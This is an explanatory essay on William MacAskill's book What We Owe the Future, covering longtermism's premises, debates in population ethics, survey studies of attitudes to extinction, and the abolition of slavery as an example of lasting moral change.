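# Longtermism as common sense in William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

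## The book and its argument

*What We Owe the Future* is a book of moral philosophy for general readers by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill. Basic Books published it in the United States in August 2022, and Oneworld published it in Britain the next month with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill argues that people alive today should care much more than they do about how life will go for people born centuries, millennia or even millions of years from now. He presents this as something most readers already half believe, but he also calls it a revolution in morality. The two descriptions fit different parts of the argument that are easy to confuse.

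### From malaria nets to the far future

According to his website, MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation. There he studies how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. He is better known for helping to found effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Forethought's staff page, *William MacAskill*, lists him as co-founder of four of the movement's organisations, including Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. In *Future People Count* (2022), a Publishers Weekly interview given before the book came out, he recalled that he began by giving more than a tenth of his income to global health charities.

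Work such as providing malaria bed nets and deworming pills for children had visible results, but efforts to improve the far future had nothing comparable. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a New York Times essay adapted from the book, MacAskill writes that the thought of improving the lives of unknown future people "initially left me cold".

MacAskill gave a blunter account in August 2022 to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord described to him the plan for Giving What We Can, and MacAskill asked what might be fundamentally wrong with it. Ord replied that perhaps they should be working on existential risks instead, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. MacAskill thought this "totally crackpot". It took him three to six months to stop thinking so and some years to accept the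 argument, and he did not turn his own work over to it until 2017.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had found it intuitive to care about future generations but doubted that anyone could do much to influence the very long term. He also doubted that preventing extinction, which he then took to be the whole of existential risk, would serve future generations better than economic growth or better education would. He had a moral doubt too, about whether it is a loss if a future person never comes to exist. Later he came to think that faster growth does little for the very long run, since technology will level off at some point and growth only brings that point forward. The work also became more concrete. In 2009 people discussed existential risks largely in seminars and on blogs; by 2022 researchers were testing machine-learning models for deceptive behaviour and developing ultraviolet lamps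 that might clear a room of viruses.

### Three premises and a name

MacAskill argues in the opening lines of the first chapter that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, there could be ten thousand future people for every person now alive. From these premises he concludes that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our ...", a view he calls longtermism.

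The claim that future people count is weaker than the claim that they count equally. MacAskill writes that he is not asking readers to give present and future interests the same weight always and everywhere, only to accept that future people matter significantly. He also calls positively influencing the long-term future "a key moral priority", which leaves room for others. He told 80,000 Hours that he is less happy to publicly defend strong longtermism, the view that it is the most important moral priority, partly because he is less sure of it.

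Until 2017, people with views of this kind mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. That description was clumsy, and it left out the possibility of improving the far future by changing values or institutions without averting any catastrophe. Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better term, and in October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism". He first defined it as a strong thesis that the book does not ask readers to accept: what matters most about an action today is how it affects the very long-run future. He later used the unqualified word for the milder view, and by November 2021 he had settled on the book's wording.

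Academic philosophers have gone on working with the stronger thesis. In a *Summary* of the paper in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend it, Thornley distinguishes an axiological version, about the value of actions, from a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill define both versions, roughly, in terms of the small group of available options whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best. On the axiological version, the option that is best overall belongs to this group in a wide class of situations. On the deontic version, so does the option the person ought to choose. Effects on the next few years or decades then matter only for choosing within the group. MacAskill suggested about a thousand years from now as a working threshold for "very long-run".

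### How the book is laid out

The book has ten chapters in five parts. Part I contains the three premises and a chapter on how people can shape the course of history. Part II covers trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good or bad civilisation is while it survives. MacAskill discusses the abolition of slavery, then value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. AGI is the main candidate for causing it. Part III covers extinction, collapse and stagnation, with AI and engineered viruses among the gravest threats to survival. Part IV is about how bad the end of humanity would be, which depends on population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Part V gives practical advice. Any test of the argument should distinguish the first chapter's claim that "future people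 count", which is presented as common sense, from the hard question in the eighth chapter of whether it would matter if those people never existed.

### What MacAskill calls common sense

MacAskill writes in both his New York Times essay and the book's first chapter that "the idea that future people count is common sense". His main illustration is a child who will one day cut herself on broken glass left beside a trail. In his view, her injury is equally bad whether it happens next week or in a century. In the same chapter, he also calls it common sense that numbers matter, so that, other things being equal, a rescuer should save ten people from a fire rather than one. He says the same of the idea that people may give extra weight to their own family and friends.

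MacAskill does not use it for the third premise, that we can improve the far future. He is much more guarded about this premise, and writes that working out the long-run effects of our actions is very hard and that he hopes to stimulate research rather than settle the matter.

MacAskill describes longtermism's premises together as simple and, in his opinion, not particularly controversial, but adds that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution" (p. 9 of the British edition). Both statements can be true if people accept the premises but fail to act on them, which is what he thinks has happened. Future people cannot vote, so politicians have little reason to think about them. They cannot trade, so markets barely reflect their interests, and they cannot publish or protest. MacAskill compares longtermism to the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage, which also sought recognition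 for people without power, and he told Publishers Weekly that seeing this continuity helped to win him over.

The comparison with women's suffrage fits a little awkwardly with the claim that longtermism is common sense. Many opponents of suffrage rejected its moral premise outright, and campaigners had to change their minds. If nearly everyone already agrees that future people count, the longtermist's task is more like persuading people to act on a belief they already hold.

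The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, argues that the first and third premises are far more contentious than MacAskill acknowledges. He also doubts that longtermism's conclusions are revolutionary, because people already have reason to worry about wars, pandemics and AI. Only his objection to the premises depends on technical questions about people who might never exist. His doubt about the conclusions also shows how loosely the parts of longtermism are connected.

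### Three claims that come apart

Longtermism holds that future people count morally, that the relevant future spans thousands or millions of years, and that improving that future should be among society's main concerns. Any one of these claims can be common sense when the others are not, and a person can accept some without accepting the rest.

Many people accept the moral premise but never think beyond their great-grandchildren. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) observe in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view, that familiar appeals to think long-term about climate change or poverty usually concern the coming decades, or perhaps a century. Longtermists want present choices to take account of effects thousands or even millions of years away, so caring about the year 2100 is weak evidence that someone is a longtermist without knowing it.

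Some effective altruists accept both the moral premise and the vast time scale but still work on other causes. The journalist Kelsey Piper spoke with several who work on cash transfers, clean water or faster vaccines, and describes their reasons in *What We Owe The Future*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. They say they do not believe anyone can predictably change future people's lives in the intended direction. Almost none say that future people lack moral importance. Piper disagrees with them about predictability, and her account is more useful because she has no wish to make the priority look doubtful. MacAskill himself had the same doubt in his early years in the movement.

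Even someone who gives the far future almost no weight can reach some of the same priorities. Wiblin brought up *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, in which the American judge Richard Posner argued that humanity is vulnerable to large disasters and that hardly anybody works on preventing them. Wiblin called the case boring and common-sense, and meant it as praise. MacAskill answered that Posner discounts future welfare by around 2 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit three hundred years away keeps roughly one four-hundredth of its value. MacAskill considers the difference important in theory, but he admitted to 80,000 Hours that it is not obvious how much it changes in practice.

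### The precedents

MacAskill points to existing habits and traditions to show that concern for future people is nothing new. The three best-known examples are in the book's first chapter. One is the disposal of radioactive waste, where people care whether it will poison anyone centuries from now. Another is a proverb about old men who plant trees in whose shade they will never sit. The third is the Gayanashagowa, the oral constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy, which requires its lords to consider coming generations. MacAskill pairs it with a remark by Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga and Seneca nations, about weighing every decision by its effect on the seventh generation. He adds more ordinary examples, such as museums, bridges and the preservation of languages.

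MacAskill repeated the waste example and the proverb to 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin added that cancer research and long-lasting buildings would feel much less worthwhile if humanity were going to disappear in 2040. The New York Times essay relies only on the broken glass example.

These examples come from very different cultures and support the moral premise well, but they give less support to the time scale. Seven generations is about two centuries, and few trees outlive a millennium. Only radioactive waste extends ordinary moral thinking to hundreds of thousands of years, which makes it MacAskill's strongest precedent. But it supports only a duty not to leave a hazard behind, and someone can accept that duty without thinking that society should spend heavily on making the distant future better. In the interview, MacAskill said that with such waste "we should think a little bit" about avoiding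 harm to people in the far future, which is a much weaker claim than that the far future is a key moral priority.

### Where the strangeness comes from

MacAskill grants that the conclusion "might just seem too wild to be true", but he attributes this to the period we live in, not to the moral premises. The world economy last doubled in nineteen years, whereas a doubling took many centuries in the farming era. Growth like this cannot go on. Even if it slowed to 2 per cent a year, after ten thousand years the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size. There are fewer than 10^67 atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth, the farthest anyone could travel in that time, so every atom would have to yield some 10^19 times the output of today's entire world. Rapid change must therefore be a brief episode in what may be a very long history, and MacAskill infers that people who live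 through it have unusual power over what follows.

The arithmetic is sound, and it makes the present look exceptional. It is harder to show that people today therefore have unusual power over the far future, because most deliberate influence might soon fade in a time of fast change. The third premise depends on something like this argument, which may be persuasive but comes from economics and physics, not everyday morality.

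In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said they should not pretend longtermism was mundane, and MacAskill agreed at once. He said its most distinctive feature was "the sheer scale" of what longtermists mean by "long term". People who accuse companies or politicians of short-termism are objecting to a fixation on quarterly profits or the next election, and would be content with plans that reached years or decades ahead. MacAskill wants people to ask whether events in their own lifetimes could have effects that last for millions or even billions of years. He thinks this question follows from accepting that future people matter and that a harm is equally bad whenever it occurs, though he conceded that asking it feels "odd, possibly even grandiose".

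## Whether future people count, and whether it matters that they exist

### Broken glass

In the full version of MacAskill's broken glass example, a hiker drops a bottle on a trail and must decide whether to clear up the shards, which could injure a child. It should make no difference when the child would be hurt because, as MacAskill puts it, "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". He compares distance in time to distance in space. People thousands of miles away matter even though we can't see them, and so do people thousands of years away.

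*Book Review*, a long discussion of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats a variant of the hiker example from an online forum. Ten years after dropping the bottle, the hiker returns, sees a child cut herself on the glass and asks her age. She is eight, so she did not exist when the bottle broke, and the hiker feels blameless. The excuse is absurd, which suggests that an act can wrong somebody who is not yet born. In both versions, though, the child will exist whatever the hiker does about the glass.

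MacAskill accepts two reasons for caring more about people alive now. We have special ties to family and friends, and we owe something to the many others, from teachers to taxpayers, whose work has benefited us. He thinks neither reason justifies ignoring everyone else. Suppose explorers found Atlantis under the sea and learned that our waste was poisoning its citizens. We would have no ties to the Atlanteans and no debts to repay, but we should still take their interests seriously.

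### How much life lies ahead

To convey the size of the future, MacAskill asks readers of his New York Times essay to imagine living every human life in order of birth. The hundred billion or so lives up to now would take about four trillion years. If the population then fell to a tenth of today's, or 0.8 billion, and humanity lasted another million years, that would add 800 trillion years of life, so 99.5 per cent of the total would still be to come. But a million years is the whole span of a typical mammal species, and humans have already existed for 300,000 years. Subtracting those leaves 560 trillion years of life to come, or 99.3 per cent of the total. The premise that most human life lies in the future is robust, because even a correction this large hardly changes the percentage.

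On this low estimate, there will be about a thousand future people for each person now alive. If the population stayed at its present size for the roughly 500 million years that the Earth may remain habitable, there would be a million for each person now alive. MacAskill adds that even a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long gives humanity a life expectancy of over fifty million years.

This arithmetic doesn't show how much the number of future people matters. If a hazard will injure people who are going to live anyway, more people means more injuries, so the number clearly matters. Extinction is different because it would prevent the people in the calculation from existing.

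### People who might never exist

Someone can agree that every future person's pain matters as much as anyone's today and still think that nothing is lost if those people never exist. This is the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up by saying that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Few people would say that a couple made the world worse by deciding not to have a happy third child, but many would say so of a couple who knowingly had a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends this pair of judgments, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.

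Plant thinks the distinction undermines MacAskill's first premise, that future people count. He agrees that a particular person who will exist in the future counts like anyone else. But almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on what we do, and it is much less clear how we could benefit or harm them. He thinks the premise should have read "hypothetical people count", and suspects that readers might have questioned that.

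Plant also attacks the claim that we can make future people's lives go better. Suppose a government adopts a policy and, because people then meet and conceive at different times, Angela is never born and Bob is born instead. Even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, the policy has not made him better off, since on the usual view existence is not better for a person than never existing. It has not made Angela worse off either, since she never exists. This is the non-identity problem, and over a few generations it affects nearly everyone. Plant says the third premise, taken literally, seems false because we can only replace some future people with others.

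This second objection would excuse a government that buries radioactive waste so carelessly that it poisons a city in three hundred years. By then the decision has changed who lives there, and if their lives are still worth living, it has made none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the burial was fine. MacAskill's best precedent for longtermism therefore depends on the idea that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person. It doesn't follow that extra people make an outcome better, so Plant's complaint about hypothetical people still stands.

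### The argument against neutrality

MacAskill takes up neutrality in the eighth chapter. He asks why, if it is bad to create a life of suffering, it should not be good to create a flourishing one, and he thinks any argument for the first claim would also support the second. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, calls that claim about the arguments much too strong. Suffering is a problem for whoever feels it, but on some views missing happiness is a problem only if somebody exists to miss it. MacAskill also pictures happy children going on to live full and loving lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is a little better because they exist. Vinding answers that these children already exist, so a believer in the asymmetry can want them to flourish without thinking it was good to create them.

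The chapter's more formal argument goes roughly as follows, in the reviewer's retelling:

1. It is bad to create a child with a medical condition that will keep her in constant pain.
2. Make the condition gradually milder, and at some point creating the child is exactly neutral.
3. It is better to create a healthy child than a child with that mild condition. This is why a pregnant woman with a vitamin deficiency should correct it.
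4. So creating the healthy child is better than creating no child.

The argument works if "neutral" means "exactly as good as having no child", but defenders of neutrality deny that it means this. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, illustrates the alternative with a world of two people whose welfare levels are 2 and 3. Adding a third person at 5 is better than adding one at 4, yet neutrality implies that neither addition makes the world better or worse. These claims are consistent if the original world and the enlarged ones are incommensurable, meaning that the original is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either of them. Similarly, someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may stay torn after the law firm raises its offer by £100.

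This reply has a problem, which the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. If two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4, neutrality implies that adding a third person at 1 does not make the world worse. But a world with all three at 3 is plausibly better than the world with levels 3, 4 and 1, since it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So it cannot be worse than the original world either, which means the added life has cancelled out one person's drop from 4 to 3. Broome points out that global warming will probably change the size of the population a good deal, and argues that believers in neutrality would have to call warming "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele replies that some versions of neutrality are less greedy than the one Broome seems to assume, but finds that some form of greediness remains.

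### The repugnant conclusion

MacAskill favours the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it. The reviewer illustrates a problem with this view using a scale on which 100 is the happiest possible life and 0 is a life the person doesn't care about keeping. A new life at 5 adds 5 to the total. World A has five billion people at 100. World B has the same people plus another five billion at 80, who take nothing from anybody. World C has ten billion people at 95, which is more equal than B and better on average. Each change looks like an improvement, but repeating the pattern gives twenty billion people at 90, then forty billion at 85, and eventually a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made the problem famous, called this the repugnant conclusion.

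The reviewer ends with a trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each, but their combined wellbeing is only a fiftieth of World A's. It would take more than fifty trillion of them to exceed World A's total.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 10, creating a hundred people with mildly good lives at 5 counts as a loss of 500, while creating one person in torment at -100 counts as a loss of only 110. The view therefore implies that it is better to create the tormented person. Another option is to rank worlds by average wellbeing. But if five billion people are suffering at -100, adding five billion more at -90 raises the average, which should not count as an improvement.

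MacAskill concludes that the total view's implication, the repugnant conclusion, is unintuitive but tolerable. He and twenty-eight other philosophers signed a public statement saying that entailing this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant worries that lay readers will take this for a grudging consensus, when many philosophers still reject the total view outright. The reviewer, probably like most people, would rather give up on finding consistent principles than leave World A, and freely admits that this is anti-intellectual.

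MacAskill thinks that we should remain uncertain between theories and give each some weight, rather than rely on the total view alone. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the total view and to a critical-level view with a threshold of 10. A new life at wellbeing *w* is worth *w* on the first view and *w* − 10 on the second, so on average it is worth *w* − 5, and the effective threshold is 5. Citing work by Ord and Greaves, MacAskill says that applying this kind of reasoning to a range of theories, including attempts to capture neutrality, yields "a low but positive critical level". Plant remarks that a low critical level is practically the same as the total view, and that a higher one would weaken the case for longtermism.

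Vinding objects that the calculation seems to leave out asymmetric views, and that including them could raise the threshold substantially. A more serious complaint is that MacAskill never asks in the chapter whether happy lives can make up for terrible ones. On the total view they can, so any number of hellish lives is acceptable if enough other people have lives barely worth living. This result is known as the very repugnant conclusion. Leaving it out is strange, since Vinding reports that MacAskill himself has called it the strongest objection to his favoured view.

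### What survives if neutrality is true

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 Boston Review essay on the book, Setiya accepts that MacAskill's premises are simple but says that his moral revolution depends on contentious and counterintuitive claims in population ethics. In Setiya's example, if eight trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves eight million lives on average, which is better than saving a million people today. In a passage that Steele quotes, Setiya answers that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same cut in risk saves about eight thousand lives, and saving the million is clearly better.

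Setiya also discusses Parfit's comparison of world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and human extinction. Many people see a bigger gap between peace and the catastrophe than between the catastrophe and extinction. Longtermists think the second gap is bigger, because humanity can recover from the catastrophe. Neutrality seems to support the majority view, but Steele shows that it also has an implication Setiya would not want. If added lives can cancel losses, they can cancel gains too, so peace may be no better than extinction, even though everyone now alive would prefer peace.

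*Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that every theory of population has ugly implications, so nobody can refute one just by listing them. This is a fair defence of MacAskill's philosophy, but it does little to support the claim that his premises are uncontroversial.

Neutrality does not undermine every longtermist aim, however, as MacAskill says in the eighth chapter. Someone who accepts it might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. A tyranny that lasted a million years would be terrible for the people who lived under it, whether or not it mattered that anyone existed then. Preventing this kind of value lock-in therefore keeps most of its importance, as do building better institutions and avoiding pollution that lasts for millennia. Denying the total view is not enough to dismiss these aims, though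 Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Setiya and Plant among the many critics who suggest that longtermism fails once we deny some theory such as utilitarianism or the total view.

The reply cannot support the argument for preventing extinction so that trillions more people can live, or for settling other planets to increase their number. Extinction would still be dreadful because it would kill everyone alive, and MacAskill notes that believers in neutrality may also mourn the loss of future art and science. Long Now Boston, a group that encourages long-term thinking, quotes a similar view, on which we should care about "the continuation of the human story" and its unfinished business rather than the number of lives. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't become stronger in proportion to the number of future people.

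Even the part about lock-in needs some care, because a tyranny would probably change how many people live as well as how well they live. A greedy form of neutrality could then cancel the harm, just as Broome fears it would cancel the harm of global warming. The reply is most secure where the future would contain lives so bad that they would be better not lived, since the asymmetry already counts creating such lives as bad.

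### What people think

Whether any of this is common sense depends partly on what ordinary people believe, and psychologists have asked them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. In their version the middle catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. Those who chose the second were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

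Some participants read a version about zebras, or one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that survivors could have a long future, or a promise that this future would be happy and free of war and crime. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people recruited through effective altruism channels who named existential risk as their most important cause.

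| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term unless they are reminded of it. The reminder roughly doubled the British and American figures. But the researchers got a clear majority of the public only when they guaranteed a wonderful future, and nobody can guarantee that in reality. Many people can therefore come to accept longtermists' reason for treating extinction as a special case, but few start out with it.

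The evidence on adding happy people is more favourable to MacAskill, though it is shaky. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. They judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts against neutrality as a description of popular opinion. MacAskill cites the study and adds that the two judgments were equally strong.

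Vinding points to other results in the study that MacAskill does not mention. Participants on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they thought it better for a population to exist than not. In a pilot study that asked about pushing a button to create a new world, the median ratio they required was a hundred to one. One of the researchers, replying to Vinding online, described another pilot in which participants rated creating a happy person at 4.4 out of 7 and creating an unhappy person at 1.4. The researcher attributed this apparently strong support for the asymmetry mostly to the wording, which involved a magical machine, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study of this kind.

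People don't consistently hold the total view either. Caviola and colleagues found that people cared about average as well as total wellbeing, and even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Philosophers cite this implication as a reason to dismiss the average view. Participants preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

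The newest study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people in the United States and China on how much they care about extinction compared with other problems. Between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. Concern for posterity plays some part, since the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

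When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When they asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to become the top priority. For the typical Chinese respondent, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

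Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same question about human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but those participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than other participants did. In another experiment, participants took a short course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size, which is the reasoning behind many longtermist calculations. The course did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction, and afterwards they thought extinction was less likely than people who had not taken the course did.

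## Whether the far future can be changed: abolition, value lock-in and AI

### A test for lasting influence

To claim that people today can improve the far future, MacAskill has to separate influence that lasts from influence that fades. In the book's second chapter, he proposes judging an event by the state of affairs it brings about. The state's significance is the average value it adds per unit of time. Its persistence is how long it lasts, and its contingency is the extent to which it would not have come about anyway, sooner or later. Multiplying the three gives the event's long-term value. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) formalize the idea in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. For the multiplication to work, contingency has to be the fraction of the state's duration that would not have happened without the event.

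Glyptodonts, car-sized relatives of the armadillo, died out in South America about 12,000 years ago. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that humans played a decisive part in most such extinctions. The loss will probably last until the end of the universe, so its persistence is enormous. But if one band of hunters had spared the animals, another would probably have eaten them, so the contingency of any single hunt was close to zero.

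In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill warns that under uncertainty one cannot simply multiply the average of each factor. Suppose a reform is worth one unit a year, and two cases are equally likely. Either it lasts a million years but would have happened anyway, or it lasts ten years and would not have happened without the reformers. On average, the reformers add 5 units of value, but multiplying average persistence by average contingency gives about 250,000. MacAskill doubts that this matters much for the book's purposes, but the moral changes that last longest may well be the ones that would have happened anyway.

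The philosopher Nick Beckstead coined the term "trajectory change" in 2013, and at first it also covered changes in how long civilisation lasts. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots humanity's value over time as a curve and measures the value of changing course as the area between the old curve and the new one. A trajectory change moves the curve up or down, whereas preventing extinction makes it longer. MacAskill guesses that civilisation, if it survives, will on average achieve less than 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If so, making the future as good as possible would gain roughly a hundred times as much as only ensuring that civilisation survives.

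### How slavery ended

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. The early hero of his account is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who kept a shop in Barbados. When starving enslaved people stole food from the shop, Lay lashed a few of them, but he later got to know them and felt deeply guilty. He then moved to Pennsylvania, where he harangued slave-owning Quakers and once staged a protest with a bladder of fake blood. John Woolman, who was probably in the audience, became a leading Quaker abolitionist, and Anthony Benezet carried the cause beyond the Quakers. In Britain, abolitionism became a mass movement. In 1814, when the government seemed ready to let France resume the slave trade, campaigners collected about 750,000 names in little over a month, roughly one adult in eight.

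MacAskill sides with historians, especially Seymour Drescher, who think the West Indian colonies were still thriving when Britain abolished its slave trade. They reject the familiar explanation that slavery had become unprofitable, and Eric Williams's earlier argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain could abolish the trade because the colonies had lost their economic importance. The colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, just before Parliament banned the trade. When Parliament freed the slaves in the 1830s, taxpayers gave the planters £20 million in compensation, and sugar cost 48 per cent more in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery.

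MacAskill also denies that moral progress made abolition inevitable. The Netherlands was in some ways the first modern economy, but Dutch antislavery petitions attracted almost no signatures. Nazi Germany, an industrial power, used some eleven million forced labourers. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown finds it surprising that the British campaign developed at all. Brown suggests that if Britain had avoided war with its American colonies, planters on both sides of the Atlantic might have united to defeat the campaign. Brown once called the movement an accident, but took the word back when talking to MacAskill because abolition had many causes.

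MacAskill's estimate is deliberately broad. If history were rerun a hundred times up to today's level of technology, he thinks at least 1 per cent of people would probably still be enslaved in between ten and ninety of the reruns.

### Whether the campaigners changed the far future

MacAskill uses the abolition story to argue that values are contingent, so a small group can settle what later generations believe. He also treats it as a model for persuading society to care about people it has ignored. Plant finds it hard to believe that nobody else would ever have abolished slavery, since in other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. If Peter Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975, someone else would soon have made the case. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, which Plant considers a generous assumption, this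 would be a great achievement but a poor example of influence over a million years. Plant thinks none of the book's other examples clearly passes all three parts of the test either.

The score depends heavily on contingency. Suppose a world without slavery is better by one unit a year, and abolition lasts a million years. If slavery would otherwise never have ended, contingency is 1 and the score is a million. If the campaigners only brought its end forward by 300 years, contingency is 0.0003 and the score is 300. That score would be the same if abolition lasted ten million years, because the campaigners would still have added only 300 years without slavery.

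MacAskill can reply that he needs only a chance of permanence. If there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery would have lasted the whole million years, and it would otherwise have ended 300 years later than it did, the expected score is about 10,300, or 34 times Plant's figure. But MacAskill's evidence is about whether slavery could have survived until now, and the claim that it could have survived a million years more is a much bigger step. The historian Michael Taylor, whom MacAskill consulted about the emancipation of the 1830s, measures the possible delay in decades. Piper allows for a delay of decades or even centuries, and concludes that abolition is hard to count as a longtermist achievement. The main justification for abolition was its benefit to people already enslaved and to their children and grandchildren.

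But the other rights movements Plant mentions are poor evidence that separate cultures would reach the same conclusions, because most of them grew up in closely connected societies. MacAskill points out that apparent moral convergence is often one powerful culture exporting its values. Attitudes to animals have differed between cultures for thousands of years. In surveys from the late 1990s, about 34 per cent of Indians were vegetarian, compared with 3.6 per cent of Brazilians. MacAskill suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had begun in India, factory farming might now seem unthinkable. This is good evidence that values can stay different for a very long time, but it doesn't show that they would do so for ever.

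Critics have also attacked MacAskill's account of the history. *What We Owe the Past*, an article in the journal *Logos*, accuses him of turning Williams into a straw man to keep capitalism out of the story. The critics complain that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. They add that MacAskill mentions the resistance of enslaved people only in passing and leaves out Lay's hostility to market values, which his source, Marcus Rediker, treats as central.

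MacAskill partly answers the complaint about Blackburn in his notes to *What We Owe the Future*. He is reporting a list by another historian, David Brion Davis, of scholars who reject Williams's account of why Britain abolished slavery. A historian can reject that account and still accept Williams's argument that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's industrialisation. MacAskill also notes that Hochschild wants to give Williams credit for the point about profits, and that revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica played important roles in advancing abolition. The criticism about Lay is fairer, because a reader of the chapter could take him for a moral reformer with a single cause, while Rediker describes a radical who wanted to remake society. Neither criticism shows that economics made abolition inevitable, and MacAskill is careful about how far historians agree. He told 80,000 Hours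 that he couldn't say what the median historian thinks, only that economic determinism is very much out of fashion.

Abolition can be a model for campaigners even if it wasn't permanent. Hochschild was struck that huge numbers of people stayed outraged for years over the rights of strangers on another continent. The London agent for Jamaica's planters was baffled that the petitioners had no grievance of their own. Longtermists hope for the same generosity towards people distant in time. But enslaved people could revolt, testify and correct campaigners' mistakes. Future people can do none of this, so the example of abolition is better at showing that sympathy can spread than at showing how to act on it.

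### Molten glass

MacAskill needs a reason to think that changes made now could last when most past changes have not. He compares history to glassblowing. Molten glass can take many shapes, but once it cools, nobody can reshape it without melting it again. Institutions and ideas likewise go through periods when they are easy to change, and then harden. One of his examples is Korea, whose division after the Second World War put one people under two systems. By 2018, income per person was some 24 times higher in the South than in the North. MacAskill thinks the values that guide civilisation can still be changed but may soon harden, which would be value lock-in.

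MacAskill looked for cases in which an inferior technology had become permanently entrenched and found almost none. Even if the standard keyboard layout were a bad one, somebody who expected to type for a million years would replace it. Carbon dioxide is a stronger example of a lasting change, since some of what we emit will stay in the air for hundreds of thousands of years and could eventually raise the seas by ten metres or more. But people may find a way to remove it. Values are different because they determine what people want to fix, so a society with bad values may be satisfied with them.

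Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. The Qin emperors of China burned books and killed scholars, but their dynasty soon fell. Confucianism guided Chinese government for most of two thousand years, but it too eventually lost its official place. Values are hard to make permanent because rulers die and their successors reinterpret the founding texts. Officials and soldiers may also refuse to obey, and rival states may invade or set an example that people want to follow.

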